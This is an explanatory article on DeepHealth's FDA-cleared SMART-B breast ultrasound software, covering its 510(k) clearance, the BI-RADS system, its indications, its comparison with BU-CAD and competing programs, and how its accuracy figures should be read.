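# DeepHealth's FDA-cleared AI software for reading breast ultrasound

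## The clearance and the background needed to judge it

DeepHealth Breast Ultrasound is software that reads breast ultrasound images. It draws a box around a lesion (abnormal-looking tissue that may be benign or malignant), describes it in standard terms, grades how suspicious it looks and drafts a report, which a radiologist then corrects and signs. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the software under the name See-Mode Augmented Reporting Tool, Breast, or SMART-B. The FDA's database entry, *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026), lists the submission as received on 30 January 2026 and decided on 28 July 2026. The clearance letter gives a later date of receipt, 30 June, which is probably that of a revised filing.

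DeepHealth announced the clearance on 30 July, and much of the press coverage followed in August. *DeepHealth Receives FDA Clearance for AI-Powered Breast Ultrasound*, by the company's communications director (Axente, 2026), reported more than 98% accuracy in localizing lesions, an 8% improvement in sensitivity for breast cancer, and a 37% reduction in the time radiologists take to interpret an exam. AuntMinnie's *DeepHealth lands FDA nod for breast ultrasound AI software* repeated all three figures and attributed them to the company. Healthcare Dive noted that the full study results were still unpublished.

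All three figures need testing, mainly against the public summary that the FDA (2026) posted with its clearance letter. The summary covers localization and sensitivity in some detail but has nothing on reading time. The FDA reviewed the submission, but Sadaf Monajemi, a co-founder of the manufacturer, prepared the summary, so its commentary on the numbers is the manufacturer's.

### Who makes, sells and owns the software

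See-Mode Technologies Pty Ltd, of Melbourne, manufactures the software and holds the clearance. DeepHealth, Inc., of Somerville, Massachusetts, distributes it in the United States. Both belong to RadNet, a listed company that runs more than 400 outpatient imaging centres.

RadNet completed its purchase of See-Mode on 4 June 2025, according to *RadNet, Inc. Acquires See-Mode Technologies for Innovation in AI-Powered Ultrasound Diagnostics* (Axente, 2025). The announcement gives no price. Regulators in Canada, Singapore, Australia and New Zealand had already cleared See-Mode's two products, one for the thyroid and one for the breast. In the United States only the thyroid product had clearance, so the breast software was new to the American market in 2026 despite its earlier clearances abroad. MarketBeat's *RadNet Q2 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025) records RadNet's chief executive, Howard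 Berger, telling investors that work on an FDA submission for the breast product was under way.

RadNet therefore owns the seller and is also a very large customer, since it plans to use the software across its own centres. Much of the early clinical experience will probably come from those centres and will need to be judged with RadNet's two roles in mind.

### What a 510(k) clearance means

A 510(k) is a notice that a manufacturer sends to the FDA before marketing a device, arguing that it is substantially equivalent to a predicate device, an earlier one already legally on sale. Roughly, the two must have the same intended use, and any difference in technology must not make the new device less safe or effective or raise new kinds of safety questions. If the FDA agrees, the manufacturer may sell the device. SMART-B is in class II, the middle of three risk classes. Its maker must follow the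 general rules on registration, manufacturing, truthful labelling and adverse event reporting, as well as special controls for this type of software. The riskiest devices usually need premarket approval instead, a more demanding process in which the manufacturer must provide evidence that the device itself is safe and effective.

Clearance is thus the result of a comparison, and it does not establish that the software helps patients live longer or avoid biopsies, or that it is better than its competitors. In its letter to See-Mode, the FDA adds that finding a device substantially equivalent does not mean the agency has found that it complies with other federal requirements. The FDA also cites a rule against presenting clearance as official approval. The two words are easy to mix up. In its 2025 announcement, for example, RadNet calls the thyroid product "FDA-approved" in the text and cleared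 in a footnote.

### An ordinary breast ultrasound exam

In most breast ultrasound, a sonographer, the technologist who performs the scan, moves a hand-held probe (the transducer) over the skin. The probe sends sound waves into the breast and turns the echoes into a live grey picture. Clear fluid returns no echoes and looks black, fat is medium grey, and the fibrous and glandular tissue is lighter. When something stands out, the sonographer looks at it from several angles and saves still images.

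The American College of Radiology's *ACR BI-RADS Atlas* (2013) describes how to record a lesion. The record usually gives the location as a clock-face position and a distance from the nipple. It should give at least two dimensions, and preferably three, in this order: the longest horizontal dimension, the vertical, and the horizontal at right angles to the first. The sonographer should save each measured view with and without the measuring marks, because the marks can hide a small lesion's edge, which is among the best clues to whether the lesion is cancer.

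A lesion also needs two perpendicular views, because an ultrasound picture is a thin slice and normal tissue can look like a lump in one slice. A lobule of fat, for example, may look round when the slice runs across it and long when the probe is turned by 90 degrees. The American College of Radiology's *Ultrasound Lexicon Summary Form* (2025) defines a mass as three-dimensional and requires it to be visible in two different planes on ordinary two-dimensional ultrasound. SMART-B also uses two perpendicular views of a single lesion.

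The radiologist then reads the images, sometimes after going back to scan the patient in person. The radiologist first decides whether there is a real finding. If there is, the radiologist describes it, compares it with earlier exams and with any mammogram or MRI, grades the suspicion and recommends what to do next. The comparison can change the recommendation. In its 2013 atlas, the American College of Radiology notes that growth of 20% or more in the longest dimension within six months may prompt a biopsy of a solid mass that had looked probably benign, but a change of 1–2 mm may reflect only a different scanning technique or position.

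That last point is one example of why radiologists call ultrasound operator-dependent. Schijf and Smithuis, in *BI-RADS v2025 Manual*, note that light pressure on the probe can make a prominent patch of normal glandular tissue look like a dark mass, which usually disappears with firmer pressure. Pressing too hard, however, closes small blood vessels and can make a lesion seem to have no blood supply. If the sonographer passes over a cancer without saving an image of it, neither the radiologist nor software can find it in the saved images. Automated scanners that sweep the whole breast reduce this dependence, and Minichetti, Cereser and colleagues (2026), in *BI-RADS v2025*, credit them with better reproducibility. Hand-held scanning, though, lets the operator check a finding against the mammogram on the spot.

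### Diagnostic exams and screening exams

A diagnostic exam follows up something already noticed, most often a lump that the patient or a doctor can feel or an abnormality on a mammogram or MRI. The sonographer often examines only the area in question. Ultrasound is also the first imaging test for young, pregnant or breastfeeding patients.

In a screening exam, the patient has no symptoms and the sonographer searches the whole breast. Mammography normally comes first, and ultrasound supplements it, mainly for women with dense breasts, whose glandular tissue can hide a cancer on the mammogram. Schijf and Smithuis report that supplemental ultrasound screening has grown in the United States since 2013, as laws requiring that women be told their breast density have spread.

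The share of women who ever have the exam is less certain. In DeepHealth's announcement, RadNet physician Jason McKellop puts it at about 40%. The references for this figure are FDA documents on mammography rules and breast density, so it is best taken as a rough estimate.

Cancer is far more common among women with a suspicious lump than among women with no symptoms, so a program that does well in the first group can produce mostly false alarms in the second. The FDA cleared SMART-B for patients with breast lesions who are having a diagnostic exam.

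### How radiologists describe and grade a lesion

Radiologists in the United States report breast imaging with BI-RADS, the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System of the American College of Radiology. It includes a fixed vocabulary for describing a lesion and a scale of suspicion tied to the patient's next step in care.

The vocabulary has five main groups of descriptors for ultrasound. The table lists the terms SMART-B uses, with the usual meanings Schijf and Smithuis give them.

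| Group | What the radiologist looks at | Terms | Usual meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | The overall outline | Oval, round, irregular | An irregular shape is suspicious |
| Orientation | How the lesion lies relative to the skin | Parallel, not parallel | Wider than tall is typically benign; taller than wide suggests growth across the tissue planes |
| Margin | The edge | Circumscribed, indistinct, angular, microlobulated, spiculated | A sharp edge all the way round often means benign; lines radiating outward often mean cancer |
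| Echo pattern | Brightness inside the lesion, compared with fat | Anechoic, hyperechoic, isoechoic, hypoechoic, heterogeneous, complex cystic and solid | Black (anechoic) usually means a simple cyst; brighter than fat is mostly benign; darker than fat can be either |
| Posterior features | Brightness of the tissue behind the lesion | None, enhancement, shadowing, combined pattern | Of secondary value; shadowing is often suspicious but also occurs behind benign masses |

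No single descriptor determines how suspicious a lesion is. An oval lesion is more worrying with an indistinct edge than with a sharp one, and "circumscribed" applies only if the whole edge is sharp.

The radiologist chooses a category based on the findings as a whole. SMART-B also outputs a category, from 2 to 5. The likelihoods and actions below come from the American College of Radiology's 2013 atlas.

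| Category | Meaning | Likelihood of cancer | Usual action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Benign | Essentially 0% | Routine screening |
| 3 | Probably benign | Above 0%, up to 2% | Follow-up at 6 months, then continued surveillance |
| 4A | Low suspicion | Above 2%, up to 10% | Biopsy |
| 4B | Moderate suspicion | Above 10%, up to 50% | Biopsy |
| 4C | High suspicion | Above 50%, below 95% | Biopsy |
| 5 | Highly suggestive of malignancy | 95% or more | Biopsy |

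The remaining categories are 0 for an incomplete exam, 1 for a normal exam and 6 for a cancer that a biopsy has already confirmed.

The step from 3 to 4A has the largest practical consequence because the recommendation changes from waiting to taking a tissue sample. Cancer is much more likely in 4C than in 4A, but the recommendation is the same. If software moves many lesions from 3 to 4A, more women will therefore have biopsies, and by definition at least 90 in every 100 true 4A lesions are benign.

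The atlas reserves category 3 for findings with a known cancer risk of 2% or less, not for cases in which the radiologist is unsure. The standard example is an oval, circumscribed solid mass parallel to the skin, most often a fibroadenoma, a common benign tumour. An isolated cyst containing debris also qualifies.

### The new edition of BI-RADS

The American College of Radiology (2025) announced a new edition, the v2025 Manual, on 1 December 2025, two months before the FDA received the SMART-B submission. The categories have stayed as they were. Minichetti and colleagues describe their overall structure as unchanged, and the division into 4A, 4B and 4C continues for ultrasound. The vocabulary has changed, though. The list of revisions to the American College of Radiology's *ACR BI-RADS v2025 Manual* (2025) includes these for ultrasound:

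- "Lobulated" returns as a fourth shape, for a generally oval mass with one or more indentations. Under the 2013 edition a gently lobulated mass counted as oval.
- "Complex cystic and solid" becomes "mixed solid and cystic". The solid part is what matters for diagnosis.
- "Combined pattern" disappears from the posterior features. If any part of a mass casts a shadow, the term is now "shadowing".
- "Non-mass lesion" is a new kind of finding: an area that is clearly different from normal tissue but has no definable shape or edge.
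- "Echogenic rind", a thick bright band around all or part of a lesion, is a new associated feature. It often accompanies cancer.

SMART-B follows the older vocabulary. The classes in the results that See-Mode submitted include "combined pattern" and "complex cystic & solid", but not "lobulated". This is probably because See-Mode labelled its study cases well before the new manual came out. Most of the differences are only in wording, but a practice that has moved to v2025 will have to translate some of the terms in the draft report unless See-Mode updates them.

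Non-mass lesions are a more serious gap. Minichetti and colleagues report that the share found to be malignant ranges from roughly 10% to 54% across studies, which is high enough that radiologists should consider a biopsy. SMART-B's published classes do not include non-mass lesions, and two of its five descriptor groups, shape and margin, do not apply to them. Buyers could reasonably ask how the software handles these lesions.

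### The basic measures of accuracy

Researchers measure accuracy by comparing each reading with the lesion's true diagnosis. In the SMART-B studies, that diagnosis came from a biopsy or, for benign lesions, from two years of follow-up. A reading counts as positive, and the lesion as flagged, if the category is 4A or higher. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Cancer | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
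| Flagged (4A or higher) | 90 | 360 | 450 |
| Not flagged (2 or 3) | 10 | 540 | 550 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Four measures come out of it:

- Sensitivity is the share of cancers that the reader flags: 90 of 100, or 90%.
- Specificity is the share of benign lesions that the reader leaves unflagged: 540 of 900, or 60%.
- Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged lesions that are cancer: 90 of 450, or 20%.
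- Negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of unflagged lesions that are benign: 540 of 550, or about 98%.

Sensitivity means little without specificity, because a reader who flagged every lesion would have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero. DeepHealth's announcement gives a figure for sensitivity but not for specificity. The FDA summary gives both. The 98% figure is for localization accuracy, which measures only whether the box is in the right place. A correctly placed box around a harmless cyst counts as a success even if the software then grades the cyst as suspicious.

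The predictive values also depend on prevalence, that is, on how common cancer is among the lesions in the sample:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

In the invented example, the prevalence is 10%. If the same reader, with the same sensitivity and specificity, read a sample in which half the lesions were cancers, the PPV would rise from 20% to 69% and the NPV would fall from 98% to 86%. At a prevalence of 1%, the PPV would be about 2%. In the study in which radiologists tested SMART-B, 290 of the 589 lesions were malignant, so the study's raw predictive values do not apply in a clinic. See-Mode recalculated them for a prevalence of 10%.

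The last measure, the area under the curve (AUC), does not depend on the cutoff the reader uses to flag a lesion. As the cutoff moves from category 5 down to category 2, the reader catches more cancers but also raises more false alarms. The AUC is the area under the curve that plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at each cutoff. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen cancer gets a higher grade than a randomly chosen benign lesion, with ties counting as half. For example, if two cancers are graded 5 and 4A, and three benign lesions are graded 2, 3 and 4B, the cancer has the higher grade in every pair except 4A and 4B. That is five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Two radiologists with the same AUC can still send quite different numbers of women to biopsy if one uses a lower cutoff.

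## What the FDA permits, and the earlier software it was compared with

Under the 510(k) clearance, DeepHealth may market SMART-B only for the uses covered by a written statement that the FDA calls the indications for use. The statement is four short paragraphs long in the FDA summary, and a few phrases in it set most of the practical limits on the software.

### The indications for use, clause by clause

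The intended users of SMART-B are "trained interpreting physicians", the doctors who read the images, usually radiologists. They do not include sonographers. By contrast, See-Mode includes medical technicians among the intended users of its thyroid product, SMART-T (FDA, 2024). Depending on how a practice sets up SMART-B, a sonographer may see its output during the exam, but a benign category on the screen is not a reason to stop scanning.

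The patients must have soft-tissue breast lesions and a referral for diagnostic ultrasound. The statement gives no minimum age and does not mention sex, so its wording covers a man with a lump behind the nipple. But See-Mode tested the software only on women aged 21 or over.

The software marks a suspicious lesion from two perpendicular views of it, then gives the BI-RADS category and the five groups of descriptors. The physician is meant to use these results while reading the images, not instead of reading them.

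A separate clause allows SMART-B to be used as structured reporting software "for further ultrasound studies". In this role, the software only copies the sonographer's measurements and labels from the images into a report template. See-Mode does not define "further", and the clause does not mention diagnostic referral. It may therefore allow a practice to use the reporting tools on exams that the lesion analysis does not cover. A practice that wants to do this should get DeepHealth's written interpretation of the clause.

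Under the last clause, physicians should not base patient care decisions solely on the software's analysis. Each BI-RADS category carries a standard recommendation, so a radiologist who signs the draft report without studying the images is in effect basing the patient's care on that analysis alone.

SMART-B's indications do not exclude breast tissue where a surgeon has removed something, or images with Doppler (a colour display of blood flow), elastography (a colour map of stiffness) or other overlays. The indications for three competing programs, described below, exclude all of these. The lack of an exclusion does not show that SMART-B works on surgical scars, and the public summary reports no results for them. Readers can check the user manual for any exclusions.

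### Three exams

The indications clearly cover, for example, a diagnostic ultrasound ordered for a 45-year-old woman after her doctor feels a lump, in which the sonographer finds a solid mass and saves two perpendicular views.

It is less clear what happens if the scan shows only normal tissue where the doctor felt the lump. In DeepHealth's announcement, Axente writes that the software helps localize "the presence or absence" of suspicious lesions. The indications do not mention absence, and every patient in See-Mode's two accuracy studies had a lesion. The published results therefore cannot show how often the software draws a box on normal tissue, or how far a radiologist can trust the software when it draws no box.

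If the sonographer finds three lesions in one breast, the patient still qualifies, and the wording covers each lesion separately if it has its own pair of views. But See-Mode describes algorithms that find "a single suspicious soft tissue lesion", and its reader study had one case per patient. See-Mode does not explain in its summary how the software would sort six images into three pairs, or whether it would detect that two views showed different lesions. The radiologist has to check that each lesion has an analysis and that both boxes in that analysis mark the same lesion.

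The third woman has dense breasts, a normal mammogram and no symptoms, and is having a supplemental screening ultrasound. The indications do not cover the lesion analysis in this exam, because she has no known lesion and no diagnostic referral. If the screening shows a mass and her doctor refers her for a diagnostic ultrasound, the indications cover the lesion analysis in that second exam.

Koios Medical, a New York company, used almost the same wording for its breast software. According to Koios's FDA summary, reproduced in *Koios DS for Breast* by the consultancy Innolitics, the wording covers any soft-tissue lesion that leads to a referral for diagnostic ultrasound, whether an earlier image or a physical exam revealed it. Koios adds that the software is not indicated for high-risk screening. This explanation does not bind See-Mode, but it supports the plain reading of the phrase.

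Physicians in the United States may generally use a cleared device outside its indications if they judge it right for the patient, but the seller may not promote such use. A medical practice using the software this way would be relying on studies of a different group of patients. Practices that do both kinds of exam will need to tell them apart before the images reach the software.

### The announcement's language about dense breasts

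Axente quotes Niccolò Stefani, who leads DeepHealth's clinical AI business. He says adding breast ultrasound lets the company support women across more "screening and diagnostic pathways", including women with dense breasts and others who may need supplemental imaging.

This can be read as consistent with the clearance. Stefani is talking about a range of products that includes software for screening mammograms. Many women with dense breasts also need a diagnostic ultrasound, for instance after an unclear mammogram, and their breast density does not exclude them from the cleared use. But "supplemental imaging" is also the usual term for the extra screening that women with dense breasts receive, and the announcement does not mention the restriction to diagnostic referrals. Someone who read only the announcement could easily conclude that the FDA had cleared the software for that extra screening.

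### The device class and its special controls

The FDA regulates SMART-B under 21 CFR 892.2090, which covers radiological computer-assisted detection and diagnosis software. Detection software marks regions of an image that may be abnormal, while diagnosis software assesses a region the user has chosen. SMART-B does both. Koios DS for Breast only assesses a region that the physician selects, so it falls under a different section, 892.2060.

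Every device under 892.2090 must meet the same special controls, which Innolitics reproduces in *See-Mode Augmented Reporting Tool, Breast (SMART-B)*. Some of them concern testing. The manufacturer must describe the algorithm and its limits, and fix the test methods in advance. It must measure how accurate the software is on its own, including whether it finds the right location, and show that the intended users detect or diagnose better with its help. The test cases must represent typical patients. The manufacturer may add cases of a particular kind, such as cancers, only if it needs them to measure performance in important groups.

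The regulation requires improvement, but it sets no minimum amount and does not require every measure to improve. A manufacturer can meet it with a better area under the curve even if specificity falls, as happened with SMART-B's readers.

Other controls concern the labelling, which includes the instructions for use. It must contain:

- the patients the device is for
- the intended way of reading with it, and how to interpret its output
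- the intended users and any training they need
- the inputs and outputs
- the compatible ultrasound equipment and imaging protocols
- the situations in which it may fail or perform worse, such as poor image quality or certain groups of patients
- a detailed summary of the tests, with results broken down by patient group, user experience and equipment

This list is useful to a buyer because the labelling has to be more specific than the public summary. For example, See-Mode writes in the summary that readers improved consistently across ages, races, lesion sizes and ultrasound machines, but gives no figures for any of these groups. A hospital can ask DeepHealth for the labelling before signing a contract and check whether it includes those figures.

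### What happens when See-Mode changes the software

According to the FDA database, the agency did not authorize a predetermined change control plan for SMART-B. Such a plan describes future changes and how the manufacturer will test them, and the FDA reviews it together with the device. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another 510(k), as the agency explains in its clearance letter for an unrelated surgical product (Innolitics, *ECHELON ENDOPATH Staple Line Reinforcement (ECH60R)*).

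Without a plan, See-Mode can update the software, but it must judge each change against the ordinary rules. Broadly, a change needs a new 510(k) if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if it is a major change in intended use. The company has to review, approve and document smaller changes, which would normally include security patches. Retraining the algorithm to grade lesions differently would probably need a new submission, and extending the lesion analysis to screening exams almost certainly would. Adopting the new BI-RADS terms is harder to classify, because it could involve minor changes like renaming a descriptor or a new task like recognizing non-mass lesions.

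Large improvements may therefore be slow to arrive. SMART-B's review took about six months from receipt to decision, and the FDA database shows that BU-CAD's took nine and a half. But a clinic that tests the software before using it has less reason to worry that the grading will change substantially a few months later.

### The failed attempt to exempt this class from review

While the FDA was reviewing See-Mode's submission, it was also considering whether software of this kind should need a 510(k). The American College of Radiology (ACR, 2021) reported that the US health department had already asked for comments on exempting such software in January 2021. According to Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the newer proposal was a petition from Harrison.ai, a radiology AI company, to exempt four classes, including 892.2090, under certain conditions.

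Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* dates the petition to 22 October 2025. The FDA published it for comment that December and denied it on 1 April 2026, after receiving more than 45 comments, most of which opposed it.

The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) objected that one earlier clearance in a class could exempt a manufacturer from review of entirely new products in that class. See-Mode had held a thyroid clearance under 892.2090 since September 2024, so such an exemption might have let it sell the breast software without FDA review. The public would then have had no FDA summary to check the announcement against.

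The FDA gave several reasons for refusing. Carey reports that the agency looked at all the devices cleared over several years under one product code for such software, and found that it had put every submission on hold at some point, partly because of problems with performance tests or results. Many of the manufacturers already had a similar device on the market. The FDA also rejected the argument that radiologists would readily notice a program's mistakes. The radiologist often does not know a patient's true diagnosis when the output appears, and may need a biopsy to find out whether a mark was right.

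The FDA suggested change control plans to manufacturers as a better way to speed up modifications. The refusal left the requirement in place, and the two breast ultrasound programs cleared in July and August 2026 both went through an ordinary 510(k).

### SMART-B beside its predicate, BU-CAD

See-Mode chose BU-CAD, made by TaiHao Medical of Taipei, as its predicate device. The FDA cleared BU-CAD on 21 December 2021. The table draws on See-Mode's comparison and on TaiHao's FDA summary, in Innolitics' *BU-CAD*.

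| Feature | SMART-B | BU-CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | With soft-tissue breast lesions, referred for diagnostic ultrasound | The same, but with lesions "suspicious for breast cancer" |
| Views of the lesion | Two | One or two |
| Marking of the lesion | A box | A box and an outline |
| Correcting the box | The user can remove it but not redraw it | The user can redraw it and have the new area analysed |
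| BI-RADS category | 2, 3, 4A, 4B, 4C or 5 | The same |
| BI-RADS descriptors | Shape, orientation, margin, echo pattern, posterior features | The same |
| Malignancy score | None | 0 to 100 |
| Report | Drafts it from the analysis and the text on the images | The user confirms or changes the results and saves them to a report |
| Viewing mammograms | Not among the listed functions | Yes, but not for the primary reading |
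| Exclusions in the indications | None | Surgical sites, images with overlays, primary reading of mammograms, mobile devices |

The only item See-Mode lists under "Differences" in its summary is that its software lacks BU-CAD's malignancy score. That score maps onto the BI-RADS categories, with 0–25 corresponding to category 2, 26–50 to category 3, 51–97 to category 4 and 98–100 to category 5. A score of 50 belongs to category 3, in which the chance of cancer is at most 2%, so the score is not a percentage risk, though it is easy to misread as one.

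A score gives the radiologist some information that a category leaves out. With BU-CAD, lesions scored 51 and 49 fall on opposite sides of the line between biopsy and follow-up, but the radiologist can see how close they are. SMART-B would show only a 4A and a 3. However, radiologists already use SMART-B's categories in their reports, so they don't have to work out what a score means.

The fixed box may matter more in daily use. If SMART-B's box includes a neighbouring shadow or cuts off part of a mass, the radiologist can delete the box or correct the report by hand, but cannot draw a better box for the software to analyse. TaiHao tested how changes to the box affected its own program. When it randomly altered the boxes by up to 20% in width and height, the AUC stayed between 0.840 and 0.846. When it shrank them, the AUC stayed above 0.8 until they had lost more than 16% of their width and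 height. See-Mode's summary includes no comparable test.

Despite these differences, the FDA found SMART-B substantially equivalent to BU-CAD, because the two programs have the same general purpose and the agency accepted See-Mode's evidence that SMART-B is as safe and effective. BU-CAD's predicates were Transpara, which analyses mammograms, and QuantX, which analyses breast MRI scans. The reader study that each manufacturer has to run is therefore much stronger evidence about a program than its chain of predicates.

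### What the thyroid product contributed

See-Mode also named SMART-T as a reference device. A reference device can support particular technical points, but the finding of equivalence depends on the predicate. SMART-T finds thyroid nodules, describes them in the American College of Radiology's TI-RADS vocabulary, and drafts a report. Like SMART-B, it runs in a web browser, reads measurements and labels from the images, and gives a category without a separate malignancy score.

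SMART-T was therefore a precedent for the parts of SMART-B that differ most from BU-CAD. The FDA summary for SMART-T shows that See-Mode had cited BU-CAD as the predicate for that product too, so the FDA had already accepted a comparison between BU-CAD and a See-Mode reporting tool. These precedents are not evidence about accuracy in the breast, where the tissue, cancers and grading system differ from those in the thyroid.

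### Accuracy studies of the competing programs

Koios DS for Breast and BU-CAD are the main earlier programs for comparison. CadAI-B Dx, from BeamWorks of Daegu, South Korea, is newer. The FDA cleared it on 12 August 2026, 15 days after SMART-B and with the same predicate, according to Innolitics' *CadAI-B Dx*. It also gives a score from 0 to 100 and measures the lesion. If the user adjusts the markings or descriptors, it recalculates the result.

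Each manufacturer ran a reader study, in which physicians read the same cases with and without the program. Koios measured the ordinary AUC. TaiHao and BeamWorks used the area under the LROC curve, a version that counts a cancer as found only if the reader also marks its location correctly.

| | Koios DS for Breast | BU-CAD | CadAI-B Dx |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA clearance | July 2019 | December 2021 | August 2026 |
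| Cases | 900 | 628 | 797 |
| Readers | 15 | 16 | 16 |
| Measure | AUC | LROC area | LROC area |
| Unaided | 0.836 | 0.779 | 0.766 |
| Aided | 0.873 | 0.816 | 0.873 |
| Gain (95% confidence interval) | 0.037 (0.030–0.044) | 0.037 (0.019–0.056) | 0.107 (0.071–0.142) |
| Sensitivity, unaided to aided | Not given | 92.3% to 93.5% | 91.3% to 94.2% |
| Specificity, unaided to aided | Not given | 31.7% to 36.1% | 36.1% to 55.3% |
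| Program alone, same measure | 0.882 | 0.820 (1,139 cases) | 0.907 (1,285 cases) |

The Koios study's main comparison probably used fewer than 900 cases. TaiHao describes the study as having 750 cases, plus 150 that tested whether each reader's assessments were consistent. Koios also reported that readers agreed more with one another when they used the program, with the average rising from 0.54 to 0.68 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement on the ranking of lesions. More agreement is welcome because readers vary so much, but readers who all follow the same program will also tend to share its mistakes.

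Readers in the BU-CAD study improved on average, but their results varied widely. According to TaiHao's counts, reproduced by Innolitics, the 16 readers corrected 790 false alarms on the 374 benign lesions with the program's help but raised 523 new ones. Six readers had more false alarms with BU-CAD than without it. Individual results ranged from a net reduction of 75 false alarms to a net increase of 47, so a practice with only three or four radiologists could easily see results different from the average. The gain in sensitivity was also too small to rule out chance. TaiHao also reported about 40% shorter reading times, a claim similar to DeepHealth's.

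CadAI-B Dx had the largest gain, and most of the improvement at the biopsy threshold came from higher specificity. Its readers included breast surgeons and other physicians who were not radiologists.

### Why the gains cannot be ranked

The studies do not show that SMART-B is better than BU-CAD or worse than CadAI-B Dx. Its gain of 0.073 on the LROC measure falls between the gains listed for those two in the table, but the size of a gain depends heavily on the cases, the readers and the way of scoring.

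The choice of cases can change the measured gain even when the program and the readers stay the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program raises readers' ordinary AUC from 0.76 to 0.84 on a set of difficult lesions, a gain of 0.08. The number of benign lesions is then doubled by adding simple cysts, which every reader ranks below every cancer with or without help. Half of all cancer–benign pairs now include a cyst and are always ranked correctly, so the program raises the AUC from 0.88 to 0.92, a gain of only 0.04.

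The real studies differ in this way. TaiHao used a difficult set of cases, with 500 of the 628 in category 4A or higher and only five in category 2. That helps explain why its readers had a specificity of about 32% without the software. This figure does not show how often American radiologists normally raise false alarms.

The readers differed too. See-Mode recruited only board-certified radiologists. Koios's readers were 11 radiologists, two breast surgeons and two gynaecologists, and three of the 15 had zero years of experience reading mammograms or breast ultrasound. Less experienced readers often have more to gain from help, so a program can look better simply because it was tested with them.

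The scoring method matters most for programs that mark the lesion's location. On the LROC measure, a reader who recognizes a cancer but draws the box badly gets no credit for it, so a program that supplies a good box can raise the score without improving the diagnosis. In See-Mode's study, SMART-B's gain was 0.073 with location counted and 0.016 without it. Koios's test did not count location, so its gain of 0.037 should be compared with the 0.016. SMART-B's gain then looks smaller than Koios's, though differences in cases and readers make this comparison unreliable as well.

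The tests also defined a correct location differently. For SMART-B, the intersection over union had to exceed 0.5, meaning that the area shared by the two boxes was more than half of the total area they covered. In TaiHao's test of BU-CAD alone, the centre of the program's box had to lie within the true region, with an overlap of at least 50%. A box that was centred on the lesion's true box, enclosed it and had 2.5 times its area would have an intersection over union of 1 ÷ 2.5, or 0.4, so See-Mode would count it as a miss. If TaiHao measured overlap as a share of the true region, the same box would pass with 100%.

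The manufacturers also confirmed benign lesions differently. When there was no biopsy, Koios accepted one year of follow-up, while See-Mode and TaiHao required two. A slow-growing cancer is more likely to be mislabeled as benign after only one year.

A fair ranking would need the same readers to read the same cases with each program, in random order and with enough time between readings to forget the cases. A practice choosing between two products could run a small version of this test on its own past exams, using lesions with a known diagnosis.

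## Reading an exam with the software, and how accurate it is alone

The 45-year-old woman whose doctor has felt a lump has a solid mass in her left breast at 2 o'clock, 4 cm from the nipple. It is 20 mm long and 10 mm deep in the first view, and 15 mm across in the second. The sonographer saves each view with and without the measuring marks, so the exam has four images.

The patient is invented, but the accuracy figures below come from See-Mode's tests of the software alone, which the FDA published. All except those for text recognition come from one test on 972 women, each with one breast lesion. See-Mode combined the 589 cases from the reader study with 383 more from two US institutions. None of the cases came from a source that had supplied training images. Two expert radiologists labelled each lesion's location, descriptors and category, and an adjudicator settled disagreements.

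### How the images reach the software

The images arrive as DICOM files, the standard format for medical images. Each file holds a picture and a header with details such as the patient's name. The user needs only an ordinary computer.

See-Mode describes the usual workflow in a brochure from before the US clearance. The software receives the images through the PACS, the radiology department's image archive. It produces a worksheet, the summary of findings that sonographers otherwise fill in themselves, and the sonographer can correct it. The findings then go into the radiologist's report template in a dictation program such as PowerScribe or M\*Modal. An American clinic may use a different workflow, since the FDA cleared the lesion analysis for physicians to use.

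Bunnell, Hung and colleagues (2024), in *BUSClean*, describe a program that sorts and cleans breast ultrasound images for research. They warn that one file may hold two pictures side by side, and that these may show different lesions, one benign and one malignant. In the FDA summary, See-Mode does not explain how SMART-B handles such files, or say whether the software analyses the views with measuring marks, the views without them, or both.

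### Reading the labels and measurements

On most ultrasound images, the sonographer's labels are part of the picture, so a computer needs text recognition to turn a label such as "left breast, 2:00" into words it can copy into a report.

See-Mode tested this step on 1,240 images from 12 clinical sites that had not contributed to its development. The software read 99.0% of the anatomy labels and 98.1% of the measurements correctly. To be scored correct on the label "Right Breast", for example, it had to return both words.

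The mass in the example has three measurements. If the 98.1% applies to each one separately and the errors are independent, all three will be right in 94.4% (0.981³) of such cases, and about one lesion in 18 will have a wrong or missing measurement. A missing number is easy to notice, but a wrong digit may not be. If the software read 15 mm as 18 mm at a follow-up exam, a stable lesion would seem to have grown by 20%, which can be a reason for a biopsy. The software would read "left" as "right" less often, but that error would be more serious.

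See-Mode does not give separate results for clock positions or distances from the nipple. In the *BUSClean* study, Bunnell and colleagues' own program correctly identified 99.2% of left and right labels but 96.7% of distances. It also did worse on unfamiliar images: among images from a hospital in Cairo, it detected the text on only 88.6% of those that had any. See-Mode's use of outside sites is therefore a strength of its test, although a clinic with unusual abbreviations could still get worse results.

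### How programs of this kind are built

See-Mode discloses little about the design of SMART-B, but researchers have published similar programs in detail. Bunnell, Glaser and colleagues (2024), in *Learning a Clinically-Relevant Concept Bottleneck for Lesion Detection in Breast Ultrasound*, started with a neural network that could already find and outline objects in everyday photographs. They then trained it in three stages, using 8,854 ultrasound images from 994 women:

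1. The network learned to find lesions, from images on which a radiologist had outlined them.
2. With that part fixed, a second part learned to predict the BI-RADS descriptors.
3. With both of those parts fixed, a third part learned to predict cancer.

Each stage of training consists of repeatedly comparing the network's output with the right answer and adjusting the network's internal numbers to reduce the error.

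In some versions of this program, the cancer prediction depends only on the descriptors, so a radiologist who corrects a descriptor also changes the prediction. In the simplest version, small corrections to incorrect descriptors raised the AUC from 0.863 to 0.885. Larger corrections, which set the right answers to near certainty, lowered it to 0.839. The researchers suggest that the network had learned from uncertain descriptors and could not handle near-certain ones well.

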